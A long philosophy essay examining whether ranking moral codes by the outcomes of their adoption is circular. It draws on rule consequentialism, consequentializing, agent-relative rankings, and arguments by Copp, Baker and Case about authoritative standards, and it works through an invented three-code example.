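# The Circularity of Ranking Moral Codes by the Outcomes They Produce

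## What does it mean to choose a moral code by its outcomes?

A moral code is a set of principles or values for how to act that a person or a whole society could adopt. Utilitarianism and the Ten Commandments are examples. Moral codes conflict, and philosophers and economists have looked for ways to choose among them that do more than restate the disagreement. One way is to consider what the world would be like if people adopted each code, then choose the code that would lead to the best world.

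Choosing a moral code by its outcomes requires a view about what makes one outcome better than another. Moral codes disagree about this as well as about how to act, so the view used to compare them may itself be one of the codes being compared. Critics therefore call the procedure circular.

In 1712 the philosopher George Berkeley wrote that the public good of mankind should guide the framing of moral rules, and that the rules should then guide everyday conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) considers him arguably the first rule-consequentialist, someone who selects rules by their consequences and then judges acts by the rules. Nilekani (2022), in the philosophy doctoral thesis *Second Order Consequentialism*, offers a recent and very general version of this view, that people should adopt the moral theory whose adoption would have the best consequences.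 The legal economists Kaplow and Shavell (2007), in *Moral Rules, the Moral Sentiments, and Behavior*, ask how a social planner would attach feelings of guilt and virtue to acts to maximize social welfare.

### The three steps

Proposals of this form share a structure:

1. List the candidate codes, the moral codes among which the choice lies.
2. Predict the adoption outcome of each, the state of the world that would result if people took it up.
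3. Rank the adoption outcomes from better to worse, and choose the code whose outcome comes first.

The list of candidate moral codes can be very open. Nilekani includes even "do whatever comes to mind first", though he doubts it would ever be chosen.

Predicting what would happen if people adopted a moral code is a hard empirical problem. The prediction has to account for the effort of learning the code in childhood and for the fact that people absorb it incompletely and apply it with their usual biases. It also has to specify who adopts the code, since a code that works well for one person among many who live differently may work badly if everyone adopts it. For example, philosophers have argued for decades about what would happen in a society where everybody decides each case by calculating the overall good. Some expect trust to collapse, because each person would fear that others will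 break promises or steal whenever they have convinced themselves that doing so serves the overall good. Others expect trust to survive. Nobody has run the experiment, but it is at least clear what kind of evidence would be relevant.

Ranking moral codes is a different task from predicting how people will behave under them, as Kaplow and Shavell's model shows. In the model, a person stands to gain a benefit *u* from an act that does harm *h* to others. Moral education has attached guilt *g* to doing the act and a feeling of virtue *v* to refraining, so the person goes ahead only if *u* is greater than *g* + *v*. That is a claim about behaviour, and it could turn out false. The planner ideally wants the act to happen only if *u* is greater than *h*. No observation of behaviour could show that to be false, because it is the planner's goal. Kaplow and Shavell treat *h* as a loss of utility to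 other people, but they add in a footnote that it could also stand for another kind of harm, such as a violation of rights. Their general conclusions about guilt and virtue would still hold, but the set of acts the planner discourages could change a good deal, and the algebra gives no reason to prefer either reading of *h*.

Nilekani deliberately leaves the same gap. He says he is defending a broad approach and is "silent about my theory of the good". Anyone who uses his procedure therefore has to supply a theory of the good.

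Choosing a moral code by its outcomes identifies a code to adopt, which need not be the true one. *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, an essay sympathetic to choosing rules by their results, warns against confusing the two, because a belief could have excellent effects on those who hold it and still be mistaken.

### Three codes and three rankings

An invented example shows exactly how the choice of a moral code depends on a ranking of outcomes. A society is choosing among three codes. The Welfare code requires people to raise total welfare. The Priority code requires them to help whoever is worst off. The Rights code forbids violating anyone's rights and requires little else. Everyone accepts the following predictions about the codes' outcomes.

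| Code adopted | Total welfare | Welfare of the worst-off | Rights violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare code | 90 | 10 | 40 |
| Priority code | 70 | 30 | 20 |
| Rights code | 100 | 5 | 5 |

People who aim at total welfare could end up with less of it than people who aim at respecting rights, because they trust each other less. If neighbours break agreements whenever they calculate that doing so would increase total welfare, everyone spends effort on self-protection, which lowers the total. The Rights code avoids that loss, but it requires so little help for the poor that the worst-off fare badly.

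Each code also implies an outcome ranking, which is how a person who held the code would order the adoption outcomes from better to worse. The ranking is by total welfare for the Welfare code, by the position of the worst-off for the Priority code, and by how few violations occur for the Rights code. The columns, read downward, give these three orders.

| Who ranks | Best outcome | Middle | Worst outcome |
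|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare code | Rights (100) | Welfare (90) | Priority (70) |
| Priority code | Priority (30) | Welfare (10) | Rights (5) |
| Rights code | Rights (5) | Priority (20) | Welfare (40) |

The society should adopt the Rights code if it ranks the outcomes by the Welfare code or the Rights code, but the Priority code if it ranks them by the Priority code. The facts are the same in every row, so more research into the codes' effects would not settle the disagreement. No outcome is an obvious compromise, because each comes last in one of the rankings. Two of the three rankings favour the Rights code, but letting the majority of codes decide is itself a choice about how to rank outcomes, and people who hold the Priority code have been given no reason to accept it.

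(The Welfare code, incidentally, loses even by its own standard. A code that recommends a rival in this way is called self-effacing.)

The same reversal can happen between codes that are closer together. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has 10,000 people in a worse-off group and 100,000 in a better-off one. In the first alternative, each member of the small group has 1 unit of welfare and each member of the large group has 10, for a total of 1,010,000. In the second, the figures are 8 and 9, for a total of 980,000, so the first alternative ranks higher. But someone who thinks that benefits matter more when they go to people who have less might count the worse-off group's welfare five times over. The totals then become 1,050,000 and 1,300,000, and the second alternative ranks higher. Any multiplier above 10/7, or about 1.43, reverses the ranking. So two people who agree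 on every prediction and care only about welfare can still choose differently because one of them gives the worse-off group's welfare 1.5 times as much weight.

### Order and size

An ordinal ranking gives only the order of the options, while a cardinal ranking also gives the size of the gaps between them. "Rights, then Welfare, then Priority" is ordinal. If the Welfare code also includes the claim that value rises in step with total welfare, its ranking becomes cardinal, and the drop from 90 to 70 is twice as bad as the drop from 100 to 90.

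With one ranking and firm predictions, the order of the outcomes is enough to choose a code, because we only need to know which outcome comes first. But predictions about whole societies are seldom firm. Suppose that an untried fourth code has an even chance of producing the Rights outcome or the Priority outcome, while the Welfare code would certainly produce its own outcome. We can't choose between these codes from the order alone. If the outcomes also have scores, a person who goes by averages can compare the fourth code's 85, the average of 100 and 70, with the Welfare code's 90, and will choose the Welfare code. If the Welfare outcome had scored 80, the order would have been the same, but that person would have chosen the fourth code. Brad Hooker's criterion, as described in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *Ideal Code, Real World*, favours the code with the greatest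 *expected* value, which can't be calculated without scores.

Not every code provides sizes for the gaps between outcomes. Someone may be sure that 5 violations are better than 20, and 20 better than 40, but have no view on whether the second gap is larger than the first. Even when two codes both provide sizes, they may have no common unit. The gap between the Rights outcome and the Welfare outcome is 10 on the Welfare code's scale and 35 on the Rights code's scale. This doesn't show that more is at stake under the Rights code, because the 10 is an amount of welfare and the 35 is a number of violations. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020), a book on how to act when unsure which moral theory is right, has separate chapters on theories that provide only an order, theories that provide sizes on a scale of their own, and comparisons between theories.

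### What the charge of circularity means

People who call the scheme circular may be making any of three complaints, and answering one may not answer the others.

One complaint is that the argument begs the question. A supporter of the Rights code argues that it would bring the most total welfare, so its outcome is the best and society should adopt it. A believer in the Priority code replies that this assumes the point in dispute, which is whether more total welfare makes an outcome better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a close parallel, the argument that capital punishment is wrong because it is murder. Everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but the parties disagree about whether an execution is murder, so the arguer is "smuggling in as settled a question that remains open". The supporter of the Rights code uses the word "best" in the same way that this arguer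 uses "murder".

The fault in such an argument is epistemic. Its conclusion follows from its premise, but the argument gives anyone who doubts the premise no reason to accept the conclusion. Whether the complaint succeeds therefore depends partly on the audience, since people who already rank by total welfare have nothing to object to. Defenders of the scheme have made the complaint themselves. *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* examines an argument that moves from the premise that morality's goal is to produce the best consequences to the conclusion that people should accept whichever theory produces them. The essay points out that many people question this premise and that the argument does not support it.

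Another objection is that comparing the codes is redundant, because the judge's values have already settled which one will win. Critics have made the same objection to T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject forbid it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism explains the objection, if people may reject a principle because it permits wrong acts, then only those who already know which acts are wrong can use the test, and they don't need it. Suikkanen (2005), in *Contractualist Replies to the Redundancy Objections*, treats this reliance on prior moral facts as one of two reasons critics find the theory redundant, and defends Scanlon against both.

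The complaint that choosing moral codes by their outcomes is circular is only half right. Suppose a woman who cares about total welfare has lived by the Welfare code for years, then sees predictions that the Rights code would produce a total of 100 and the Welfare code 90. She now has reason to give up the Welfare code, because she has learned something important about means. But she can't learn from this procedure whether total welfare was the right thing to care about, and if that was her question, the comparison didn't help. Contractualists reply to their own critics by not counting "because it is wrong" as a reason for rejecting a principle. A similar reply here would require a way to rank outcomes without relying on moral judgments, and it is far from obvious that there is one.

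The remaining objection is that any standard used to rank moral codes needs a further standard to justify it. To defend ranking codes by total welfare, one could list the possible standards, predict what would happen if people chose codes by each of them, and take the standard with the best result. But that result is best only by some standard, which needs defending in turn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* defines an infinite regress as a series with a first member and no last, in which each member leads to the next. Some regresses are harmless, such as the series of natural numbers, in which every number has a successor. Whether a regress damages a theory can depend on the theory's purpose. Someone who only wants to know which code would do most for total welfare doesn't need to justify that standard, but someone who wants a justification that presupposes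 no standard at all won't find one, because the answer at every level relies on another standard.

It also doesn't help to check the standard against particular cases instead of appealing to a higher standard. This raises an ancient puzzle called the problem of the criterion, or "the wheel". We need a criterion to pick out the true cases, but we need some true cases to test the criterion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* includes a moral version from Michael DePaul, who pairs the question of which actions are right with that of what the criteria of right action are. Roderick Chisholm, who revived the puzzle in the twentieth century, held that every response to it begs the question, including the sceptic's. If he was right, anyone who stops the regress at one standard will face the charge of question-begging from those who would have stopped it at another.

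Choosing a moral code by its outcomes requires a way to rank those outcomes. A planner can declare a standard in advance, as Kaplow and Shavell do with social welfare, or each code can supply its own. Someone might look for a standard with so little moral content that all sides could accept it, such as whether the society survives, or might combine the rankings of all the codes into one. The ranking could also depend on people instead of codes, using either what those who would live under a code say about how they like it or their preferences about which preferences to have.

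## Is a ranking of outcomes already a moral code?

Philosophers distinguish a theory of value, which ranks outcomes as better or worse, from a theory of right action, which covers what people should do. A theory of value contains no instructions, so someone can believe that a world with more welfare is better and still wonder whether she has to bring it about, or whether she may break a promise to do so.

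To get instructions from a ranking of outcomes, we have to add a principle that links the ranking to something people can choose. Different principles can turn the same ranking into codes that conflict in daily life. In the example of the three codes, the ranking by total welfare put the Rights code's outcome first. If we add "do what leads to the best outcome", people must judge every act by its effect on total welfare, which is the Welfare code. If we add "adopt the code that leads to the best outcome", people must take up the Rights code and keep their agreements even when breaking one would raise total welfare.

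Other codes fit that ranking too. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, makes up a "satisficing" code, under which people need only do well enough, not as well as possible. It permits any act whose outcome contains at least 0.8 times the welfare of every alternative. Suppose the available outcomes contain 120, 100 and 80 units of welfare. A satisficer and a person who must do what is best agree about which outcomes are better, but the satisficer may choose either 120 or 100, while the other person must choose 120.

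Even "do what leads to the best outcome" has more than one reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* borrows an example from Frank Jackson, in which wonderful things will happen if he raises both arms, acceptable things if he raises neither, and dreadful things if he raises only the left. He is free to raise both, but in fact he won't raise the right arm if he raises the left. Philosophers who rank these outcomes in the same way disagree about whether he ought to raise his left arm. Some say he ought not to, because dreadful things would in fact follow. Others say he ought to, because raising it is part of the best thing he could do.

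Taken literally, then, the charge that whoever supplies a ranking has supplied a moral code is false.

### Rewriting a code as a ranking

The charge looks stronger if every moral code is equivalent to some ranking. Several philosophers have argued that this is so, in a project they call consequentializing. In *Structures of normative theories*, Dreier (1993) gave a simple method, which is to count whatever features of an act a code treats as important among the act's consequences. If a code forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, a broken promise becomes so bad that no amount of anything else can make up for it. The method needs a broad notion of an outcome that covers everything that would be true if the person acted, including the act itself.

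Suppose a believer holds that God's will makes acts right and that God wills us to keep the Ten Commandments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of this view rewritten as a ranking of outcomes. In it, outcomes where the agent keeps the commandments rank above outcomes where she breaks one, and an act is right if no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. Both versions forbid lying and murder, but for different reasons.

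In *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007), Douglas Portmore argues that any plausible moral theory can be rewritten as a ranking of outcomes. If he is right, choosing a ranking and following "do what leads to the best outcome" amounts to choosing a code, and every plausible code can be chosen this way. According to S. Andrew Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017), Dreier has since gone further and now holds that a code and its rewritten version are the same view in different notation, like one temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. An argument about rankings would then be an argument about codes.

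Portmore can't accept that conclusion. He rewrites theories because he thinks the new version is more plausible than the old one, and, as Schroeder points out, that can't be so if they are the same theory. Schroeder also gives a reason to doubt Dreier: many people think the goodness of an outcome is only one of the things that make an act worth choosing. He cites a view that Robert Nozick sketched, on which we should maximize the total happiness of all living beings but must never use or sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and we can trade one creature's gain against another's loss, but the constraint only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden. Someone with this view could tell us how she ranks every outcome without telling us about the constraint, which is also part of her moral code.

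The most general version of the recipe ranks the outcome of every act that a code permits above the outcome of every alternative that it forbids. We therefore have to know what the code permits before we can write down the ranking. A ranking obtained this way can't help anyone decide whether to adopt the code, so the complaint of question-begging is correct here.

Not every ranking comes from a code in this way, because people have views about outcomes that don't depend on their views about acts. Suppose Sergio can rescue only one of two groups of drowning people, and my child is in the smaller group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we may judge both that Sergio ought to save the larger group and that I ought to prefer that he save the smaller one.

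### Killing one person to prevent five killings

Codes that contain constraints are the hardest to rewrite. A constraint forbids a kind of act even when doing it is the only way to prevent more acts of that kind. For example, suppose the mafia will kill five innocent strangers unless you kill a sixth. Many people think you must not kill the sixth.

If killings are bad and more of them are worse, the outcome with one killing ranks above the outcome with five. This obvious ranking wrongly implies that you should kill one person to prevent five killings.

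Putting your refusal first for everybody may not repair the ranking. Suppose that in one possible world Anna kills one person and Ben kills nobody, and in another Ben kills five people and Anna kills nobody. If Anna chooses between these worlds, the constraint requires her to choose the one where Ben kills five. If Ben chooses, it requires him to choose the one where Anna kills one. No single ranking can put each world above the other. Brown gives an argument of this form, with one violation on each side. He assumes that any person could face a choice between any two worlds, which he admits is unrealistic. Without that assumption, the contradiction might never arise.

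The usual solution is an agent-relative ranking, one that differs from person to person. As Hammerton (2020) describes it in *Relativized Rankings*, an outcome in which an agent kills an innocent person is worse relative to her than any number of killings by others. Anna's ranking and Ben's ranking are then both correct, each for its owner. A few philosophers have tried to keep one ranking for everyone by treating killing to prevent killings as an especially bad kind of act. Hammerton replies with a case in which I can ensure either that I don't kill someone out of revenge or that you don't. The constraint against killing requires me to ensure that I don't, and an aim we share can't explain why.

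Making the ranking relative to the agent may not be enough. Hammerton imagines a Raskolnikov who knows that he will murder several people in the next few days unless he murders one person now. If he ranks outcomes by how many people he kills, he should commit the murder. Portmore and some others accept that result. Frances Kamm and others reject it. They reason, as Hammerton explains, that if preventing someone else's murders can't justify killing an innocent person, it is hard to see why preventing one's own later murders should. To express their view, the ranking must also be relative to time, so that, relative to the agent now, her killing someone now is worse than any number of killings by others, or by herself at other times. Louise (2004), in *Relativity of Value and the Consequentialist Umbrella*, also concludes that properly describing non-consequentialist theories requires both kinds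 of relativity.

The three rankings give different advice:

| Killings that matter most in the ranking | Others will kill five unless she kills one | She will kill five later unless she kills one now |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone's, at any time | Kill | Kill |
| Her own, at any time | Refuse | Kill |
| Her own, now | Refuse | Refuse |

The project's appeal lay in the thought that bringing about the best outcome is always permissible. Critics doubt that relative rankings preserve that appeal, and Mark Schroeder (2006) argues against Portmore in *Not So Promising After All* that they don't.

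Relative rankings are also impractical for choosing a moral code, because a society that wants one code for everybody needs one ranking, and relative rankings give each person her own. If everyone treats her own killings as the worst thing that can happen, Anna will favour the code under which she kills least, however many people Ben kills. If everyone gives special weight only to what she does now, that weight disappears when the society chooses its code, because nearly all the killings that depend on the choice are in the future. So the features that let a ranking express a constraint either make it useless for the third step of the scheme or disappear before that step begins.

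### Codes that no single ranking can express

Brown works out exactly which codes resist. He counts a theory as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds, the same for everyone, such that the right acts are always those that lead to the top-ranked world or worlds available. He then proves that a theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

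- **Agent neutrality:** people who face the same options may do the same things.
- **No moral dilemmas:** in every choice, at least one option is permissible.
- **Dominance:** if *x* is right and *y* is wrong in one choice, then *y* is never right in any choice that includes *x*.

Codes with constraints violate agent neutrality, as Anna and Ben showed. Brown considers letting the good differ from person to person, but objects that there would no longer be one thing for everyone to maximize.

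A code can fail the second condition if it forbids every rights violation absolutely and recognizes so many rights that people sometimes can't avoid violating one. Everything they could do is then wrong. But a complete ranking of a finite list of options always has something at the top, so it always leaves something permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two responses. Dreier dismisses codes with such dilemmas as implausible. Martin Peterson suggests a circular ranking, with A above B, B above C and C above A, so that each option ranks below another. A circular ranking wouldn't help us choose a code, because another code would rank above whichever one we chose.

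Brown's satisficing code fails dominance. When the options contain 120, 100 and 80 units of welfare, the cut-off is 0.8 × 120 = 96, so choosing 100 is right and choosing 80 is wrong. If the 120 is replaced with 60, the cut-off falls to 0.8 × 100 = 80, so choosing 80 becomes right even though 100 is still available.

Brown thinks these limits help consequentialism, because a theory that fitted every possible code would have no content. They are a problem, though, for anyone who hoped that choosing a code by its outcomes would be neutral. The codes that don't fit can still be candidates, since we can predict what would happen if people adopted them. But even before we make any predictions, the single ranking we use to choose among the candidates can't include everything those codes say.

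The satisficer objects instead to the instruction to adopt the code with the *best* outcome. She accepts the ranking by total welfare, but in the example she would be content with any code that scores at least 80. She therefore permits both the Rights code (100) and the Welfare code (90), and excludes only the Priority code (70).

### Counting violations

The example had the Rights code rank outcomes by how few rights violations occurred, which many of the code's supporters would reject. Nozick called this kind of view a "utilitarianism of rights" because it only replaces happiness with violations as the quantity to add up.

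Nozick himself sees rights as constraints on what each person may do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that A may not kill B even if that is the only way to stop W from killing X, Y and Z. A must refrain because B is a separate person with his own life, whom A may not use for other people's benefit, and not because refraining helps keep the number of murders down. Schroeder reports a related view from Kamm, who bases constraints on people's inviolability, meaning that others may not permissibly violate them. Our acts can change how many people suffer violations, but not whether people are inviolable, so counting violations cannot measure inviolability.

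Adding a fourth code to the example shows the difference. The Prevention code lets officials violate one person's rights whenever this will prevent several other violations. Suppose everyone predicts that it would lead to 3 violations, compared with 5 under the Rights code. The Prevention code now ranks first by number of violations. Someone who believes in constraints will still reject it, because it permits what she thinks nobody may do. The Rights code came first in the original example only because no rival happened to produce fewer violations.

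A defender of the scheme could reply that adopting a code doesn't violate anyone's rights, so a believer in constraints is free to want fewer violations and to choose a code accordingly. She can agree that 3 violations are better than 5, just as Nozick could agree that one death is in some sense less bad than three. But she denies that the better outcome permits her to live by the Prevention code. She rejects the principle "adopt the code that leads to the best outcome", which stays the same whether outcomes are ranked by violations, welfare or anything else.

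### How much the ranking decides

The best reply to the charge is that a ranking can limit the choice of a code without being a whole code. Several codes can share one ranking, as we saw with total welfare. A ranking can also be partial, leaving some pairs of outcomes unordered. Brown argues that under such a ranking, an option counts as one of the best if no other option is better. He compares this to promising to show a visitor one of the most impressive sights in Britain and taking her to Salisbury Cathedral. She has no grounds for complaint if Stonehenge is neither more impressive than the cathedral, nor less impressive, nor equally impressive.

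Suppose the society ranks one outcome above another only when the first has more total welfare, a better position for the worst-off and fewer rights violations. That would rule out a code with a total of 60, a worst-off score of 4 and 50 violations, since all three original codes do better on every measure. But it wouldn't rank any of the original three above another, so the society could still adopt any of them. To get a single winner, it would have to decide how much each measure counts, which is what the supporters of the three codes disagree about.

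So a weaker version of the charge still holds. Someone who supplies a complete ranking hasn't written the rules people will live by, and the winning code may surprise her, as the Rights code would surprise someone who cared only about total welfare. But the scheme adds its own principle, "adopt the code that leads to the best outcome", and once the predictions are fixed, her ranking determines which codes can win. If she knows the predictions, she can choose the winner by choosing the ranking. A believer in constraints is worse off than the others, because even if she wrote the ranking herself, she would have to give up her code if another one scored higher.

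## What gives one standard the authority to judge the others?

Suppose a society decides to choose its moral code by total welfare. Believers in the Priority code will ask why the society should judge their code by total welfare rather than by the position of the worst-off, the standard they would have used. The society could answer that total welfare matters more than any other standard. In *The Ring of Gyges*, Copp (1997) argues that no standard can be supreme in this way.

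Copp discusses the conflict between morality and self-interest using Plato's story of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible, murders the king and takes the throne. If Gyges would be better off as king, then he ought to kill the king as far as self-interest goes, but morally he ought not to. People want to know what he ought to do *simpliciter*, which means without a qualification such as "morally" or "for his own good". Copp argues that when morality and self-interest conflict, there is no fact about what someone ought to do *simpliciter*.

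### The argument against a supreme standard

Baker, in *Skepticism about Ought Simpliciter*, quotes the central passages. The argument runs as follows:

1. To call a standard S the most important is to say that some authoritative standard R ranks it above all others.
2. R is either S itself or a different standard.
3. If R is S, its ranking carries no weight. Morality comes first by moral standards, but self-interest comes first by the standards of self-interest.
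4. If R is a different standard, it needs authority of its own, since a favourable ranking by just any standard would carry no more weight than S's ranking of itself. To have enough authority, R must be the most important standard. But then S is not.
5. Therefore no standard is the most important.

In a footnote, Copp considers two ways to escape step 4. The first is that R and S are equally important, but something has to make them equal. If it is only that each ranks the other highly, we have the same circle with two standards instead of one. If a further standard T ranks them as equals, we have to ask how important T is. The second is that R and S cannot be compared. S would then owe its high rank to a standard of uncertain importance, and some other standard might outrank R and place S below a rival. Ruling that out would require yet another standard, and Copp sees no way to stop the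 regress.

### From self-interest to moral codes

When a society chooses among moral codes, S is the standard it uses to rank the outcomes of adopting each one. S serves as a master code, a moral standard used to choose among the candidates without having been put to the same test. R is whatever makes S the master code.

We can check step 3 with the three codes. Suppose the society judges each possible standard by the outcome it would lead to.

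| Standard used to choose | Code chosen | Total welfare | Welfare of the worst-off | Rights violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | Rights code | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Position of the worst-off | Priority code | 70 | 30 | 20 |
| Fewest violations | Rights code | 100 | 5 | 5 |

Choosing by total welfare gives the highest total, choosing by the worst-off gives the worst-off the most, and choosing by violations gives the fewest violations. If the predictions are correct, these results are guaranteed, because each standard selects the outcome that scores best by its own measure. Since every standard passes this test, passing it is no evidence for any of them. Codes can fail the equivalent test, as the Welfare code did when the Rights code's outcome scored higher than its own by the Welfare code's measure.

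In other respects the argument fits moral codes less well. Both verdicts about Gyges can be true, because one is about morality and the other about self-interest. But moral codes answer the same question, so if one permits an act that another forbids, they can't both be right. A believer in the Priority code can therefore say that her standard should judge the others because it is the true one. The argument about Gyges doesn't show that she is wrong, but her answer is unlikely to persuade people who are still working out which standard is true.

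Copp also looks for a standard that outranks every other, including self-interest, but the society only needs one with the authority to settle a single choice. This matters for step 4. A football league can authorize a referee without refereeing any matches, and the league's higher position doesn't undermine his decisions. In the same way, R could authorize the use of total welfare to judge moral codes and still be more important than total welfare, without contradiction. We would still have to ask what authorizes R, but that is a separate problem, the familiar regress of standards.

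### Importance that nothing explains

*Just Plain "Ought"* (McLeod, 2001) defends the unqualified "ought" against this argument. Baker rejects the unqualified "ought" for other reasons, but agrees that the argument fails. The argument wrongly assumes that a standard can be supreme only if some ranking makes it so. An honest woman who says that she is honest is right, although saying so isn't what makes her honest. Likewise, a supreme standard could correctly rank itself first without that ranking being what makes it supreme. Its supremacy could be primitive, a basic fact with no explanation.

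Unexplained facts count against a theory, but many philosophers already accept some in this area. Those who think that normative facts (facts about what we ought to do or have reason to do) lie outside the natural world usually hold that the most basic of them have no explanation, so for them an unexplained fact about which standard is supreme is a small addition. Those who think that normative facts are natural facts can say that a natural fact, rather than a ranking by another standard, explains a standard's supremacy.

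This is a good answer to Copp but doesn't help the society much, because a believer in the Priority code can say that the position of the worst-off simply is what matters most, and a believer in the Welfare code can say the same about total welfare. In *The Fragmentation of Authoritative Normativity*, McPherson and Plunkett (2024) similarly challenge anyone who treats the authority of a single standard as a brute fact to give a reason to think that such a fact holds, even if it is possible.

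### What "authority" could mean

Baker's own objection is that the unqualified "ought" doesn't solve Gyges's problem. Gyges already has too many oughts, and this adds another. Even if he ought, without qualification, to kill the king, he still morally ought not to. The new "ought" helps only if it "trumps" or "overrides" the others or has more "authority", and these are metaphors from card games and politics.

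When we try to replace the metaphors, our explanation is either circular or about something else. We might mean that Gyges *ought* to follow the unqualified "ought" when it conflicts with self-interest. But for his own good he ought to follow self-interest, so the "ought" in our claim must itself be the unqualified one, whose authority we were trying to explain. We might mean instead that the unqualified "ought" is the one that will in fact move him to act. That isn't circular, but it is a claim about psychology, and a strong enough desire would also move him.

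Baker argues that taking everything into account is not enough to give the unqualified "ought" authority, because another standard could take the same things into account and weigh them differently. The three codes show how easily this happens. Two judges could both score an outcome by adding total welfare to the welfare of the worst-off and subtracting the number of violations, but one of them could count the welfare of the worst-off twice.

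| Code | Score with equal weights | Score with the worst-off counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare code | 60 | 70 |
| Priority code | 80 | 110 |
| Rights code | 100 | 105 |

One judge chooses the Rights code and the other chooses the Priority code, although both have considered everything. Saying that the authoritative judge considers everything *as it ought to be considered* would use the "ought" we wanted to explain.

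Baker finds one possible account that avoids both problems, in which all reasons, including moral and prudential ones, belong to a single pool. The unqualified "ought" would then rest on the whole pool and the moral "ought" on only one part. But it is unclear where to put the reasons that come from social conventions such as etiquette. If they lie outside the pool, we haven't explained why the unqualified "ought" outranks etiquette. If they lie inside, so do the reasons from the Mafia's code of silence, and a mafioso has a genuine reason to torture an informer even if he has come to hate the Mafia. Baker considers this coherent but too strange to be what anyone means by authority.

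There is some evidence that people understand the unqualified "ought". Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a sick man, Alfred, who asks whether he ought to take a medicine that would cure him but tastes awful. If we tell him that he ought to for the sake of his health but not for the sake of enjoyment, he will probably repeat the question. Baker suggests that Alfred is asking for an "ought" that will move him to act, much as we might ask a friend to suggest a restaurant, hoping she will name one we like. That fits some requests for advice. But Alfred might also worry that the advice that moves him will be bad, which is hard to explain if he only wanted to be moved.

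McPherson and Plunkett give a simpler example, in which Jacob writes a list of rules for his treehouse, including one that visitors must speak in rhyme. Most people feel they grasp the difference between what a visitor ought to do under Jacob's rules and what the visitor really ought to do. Anyone who argues that this difference makes no sense has to explain why it seems so clear.

Even if Baker goes too far, his argument is a useful warning about choosing a moral code. When a society calls total welfare "authoritative," it may only be repeating that it ought to use total welfare, which believers in the Priority code deny. Or it may only be reporting that it does use total welfare, which nobody disputes.

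### Taking sides without proof

People can commit to a standard they can't prove correct. *Deflationary Normative Pluralism* (Tiffany, 2007) compares this to supporting one ice hockey team, the Canucks, over another, the Maple Leafs. A fan can be wholehearted, and even regard support for the Leafs as a character flaw, without believing that a deep truth justifies her loyalty. Tiffany thinks someone can side with morality or self-interest in the same way. We can always ask how to weigh one kind of reason against another, but every answer comes from some standpoint, and each person has to choose which standpoint to take.

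A society that judges outcomes by total welfare could consistently use the scheme, and it would adopt the Rights code. But it could not claim to have shown that people who judge outcomes by how the worst-off fare had made a mistake.

In *Normative Pluralism Worthy of the Name Is False*, Case (2016) argues that this position is unstable. Tiffany seems to allow every coherent standard to generate reasons, which would include the "Constitution of the Satanic Grave Robbers Society" (an example Case borrows from Dale Dorsey) and the opposite of every familiar standard, such as rudeness and self-destruction. There would then be unlimited reasons for and against everything, and no change in circumstances could make one option better supported than another. Case thinks this amounts to having no reasons at all. He compares it to colonial Burma, where British officers insisted on the title *Thakin*,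 or "master", and supporters of independence began using it for each other, so that it no longer set anyone apart.

Tiffany could say instead that only the standards a person supports give that person reasons. But then the person's attitudes decide which standards count, and Case argues that those attitudes become the single standard behind all the others.

A pluralist can also limit which standards count. In later work, Copp admits only those that help people cope with problems such as living together peacefully. Tiffany asks why these problems count rather than others, since a group of anarchists might despise security. Case objects that any such list seems to be chosen using the standards already on it. Morality, self-interest and etiquette might all support one view of which problems matter, but immorality, self-destruction and rudeness might all support the opposite view.

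He thinks the unqualified "ought" escapes this difficulty because it is authoritative by definition. He admits that finding out what we ought to do in this unqualified sense is a further problem, but for a society looking for a master code that is the whole problem, because a definition of authority doesn't settle whether total welfare has any.

In Case's other argument, Gyges has a third option. The king is about to abdicate, and the Lydians will choose his successor by a magic contest that Gyges can legitimately win with his ring. Entering the contest is as good for him as murder and as moral as remaining a shepherd, so he surely ought to enter. But morality alone would also permit him to remain a shepherd, and self-interest alone would also permit the murder. The "ought" that singles out the contest therefore seems neither moral nor prudential.

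This objection is strong against the claim that there is *never* an overall verdict, but weaker against Copp, who denies one in cases of conflict and accepts in a footnote that there may be one when all the standards favour the same option. The society has to ask which column has authority because none of its three codes equals the best figure in every column. It wouldn't have to ask if some code scored 100 for total welfare, 30 for the worst-off and 5 for violations.

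### More than one kind of authority

Most of these arguments assume that if authority exists, there is only one kind. McPherson and Plunkett explore a possibility they call Discord, in which several accounts of authority are equally good and the standards those accounts pick out can conflict. They don't endorse Discord but think there is enough evidence for it to deserve attention.

Some of the evidence comes from McPherson's earlier account. Suppose you conclude that morality requires you to stay and help, while prudence favours taking the money and running. You then ask what you ought to do, given both. On his account, an authoritative "ought" is one suited to settling that question, and what it requires depends on what counts as succeeding in making a non-arbitrary choice. But our idea of an arbitrary choice is imprecise, and we could make it precise in several ways, each giving a slightly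 different "ought" with an equal claim to authority.

Ranking outcomes and deciding what to do are different tasks, and each may have its own authoritative standard. Two people might agree that the world would be better if a surgeon killed one healthy person and used the organs to save five, yet disagree about whether the surgeon ought to do it.

If so, an outcome ranking could have full authority over which outcome is best but none over which code to adopt. That would fit the view of the believer in constraints, who agreed that 3 violations are better than 5 but still refused to live by the Prevention code.

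Someone who believes in a single kind of authority could reply that only the question of what to do is truly authoritative, and that evaluations matter only insofar as they bear on it. McPherson and Plunkett take this reply seriously, but point out that it doesn't affect the evidence from imprecision, since "arbitrary" is just as imprecise when we consider only what to do.

### Which "ought" should we use?

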